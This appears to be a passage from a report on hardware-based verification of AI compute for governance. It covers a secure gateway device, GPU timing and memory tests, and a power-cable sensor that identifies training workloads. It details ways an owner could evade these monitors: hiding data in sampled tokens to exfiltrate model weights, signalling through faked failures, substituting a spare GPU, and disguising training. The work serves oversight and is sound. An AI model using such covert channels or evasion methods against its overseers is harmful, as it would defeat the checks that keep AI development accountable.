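Storage would also be affordable. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, at 200 bytes per token, sends 40 gigabytes per second. The owner would have to store about 1,260 petabytes over a year. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The verifier would need another 200 petabytes to store one hash for every token. These are upper limits, because the owner could probably reconstruct the packaging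 around each token instead of storing it, and one hash can cover many tokens.

The remaining weakness is the model's output. A language model usually chooses its tokens partly at random, so an owner could use those choices to encode a secret message. Rerunning the model with the same random numbers exposes most of this. But GPUs may round numbers differently from one run to the next, so the verifier has to tolerate small deviations. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an owner could still hide about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 GPUs at full capacity, that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a terabyte of model weights in less than three days. This worst case assumes the owner can manipulate every reply. Software that makes a model's calculations exactly repeatable could remove much of this hidden capacity, and DeepSeek published some in 2026.

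Faked hardware failures are a much smaller channel. In a cluster of the same size, an owner could encode about 13 bits by choosing where each reply breaks off. At 96 failures a day, that is roughly one long sentence per day. Copying a model this way would take far too long, but a sentence could be enough to report the answer to an important question.

Nobody has yet shown that the complete Secure Gateway Device works. A Python simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have built devices that clean headers at the higher speed, so the gap is probably not fundamental. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. A real deployment would also need guards and inspections to rule out other ways to communicate, such as a hidden radio or signals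 sent through the power lines.

### Timing a GPU's answers

A verifier could give the GPUs its own tasks and measure how long they take, instead of monitoring the owner's traffic. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) presents four such tests for cases where neither the host nor the GPU can be trusted.

The verifier can give the GPU three kinds of puzzles: searching for a number whose hash meets a certain condition, multiplying large matrices, and completing a long series of steps that it cannot perform in parallel. Checking the answers takes little computation. If the GPU is busy with other work, the answers arrive late.

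The remaining test checks what is in the GPU's memory. The verifier first fills part of the memory with random data. At an unpredictable time, it sends a new random number and asks for a hash that depends on both. An owner who had moved the data to the host's memory to make room for a secret workload would have to fetch it over a slower connection. Fetching 64 gigabytes over a link of 64 gigabytes per second would add about a second.

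Monfared and colleagues ran the hash puzzle on an NVIDIA T4, a small data-centre GPU, while the GPU was also running a language model. A model using about 2 gigabytes of memory delayed the answers moderately, and one using about 9 gigabytes delayed them more. The puzzle can therefore show that a GPU is busy, but not what it is doing.

The time needed to solve the hash puzzle also depends on luck. Solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the average of n times has a relative standard error of about 1/√n. The verifier would need about 400 answers to detect a 10% slowdown at two standard errors. The sequential puzzle's solving times vary much less. All three puzzles use a lot of power if they run continuously, whereas the memory test runs only occasionally.

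The tests use small rounding differences to recognise a GPU's model, but they cannot identify an individual GPU. Monfared and colleagues accept that another GPU of the same model could solve the puzzles instead. That is a serious gap if the owner may have undeclared hardware, because the declared GPU could do secret work while a spare one solved the puzzles. Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as indicators of use, not as proof.

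### Measuring the power cable

A sensor on a GPU's power cable does not rely on data reported by the GPU. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* used a current sensor clamped around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200 GPU, taking 10 million readings per second. Its 930 five-second recordings covered training and inference for 17 open language models, as well as 25 conditions without AI work. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data.

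Training is recognizable mainly by the step that updates the model's weights. Memory speed probably limits this step, so the GPU draws less power than during the calculations before it.

The researchers then disguised training in four ways and made another 680 recordings. The table shows how often the classifier still recognised training. In the last column, the classifier had learned from three of the disguises and was tested on the other. The ranges are 95% intervals across the 17 models.

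| How the training ran | Classifier without examples of disguises | Classifier trained on other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 94–100% | 100% |
| With weight updates split into pieces | 100% | 100% |
| At reduced speed | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixed with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Updating only a small set of added weights, mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |

An extra rule that checks for the brief dip in power during an update raised the last figure to 98–100%. The researchers designed this rule for the disguise that had worked best, so the result does not show how well the classifier would recognise a new one. The disguises also reduced training speed by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary full training, so an owner using them would need more GPUs or more time.

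In an earlier study, a classifier that used the GPU's own counters recognised only 42.6% of its hardest cases, which used a similar disguise. The two figures come from different tests. The owner could not deceive the probe just by falsifying readings in software, and would have to change the computation itself or interfere with the sensor. The verifier would therefore need access to the building, tamper protection for every probe and probably a continuous presence on site.

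The probe cannot show which model the owner is training or for what purpose. The study also covers only one GPU and models with up to 21 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work on other hardware or when thousands of GPUs train a much larger model.
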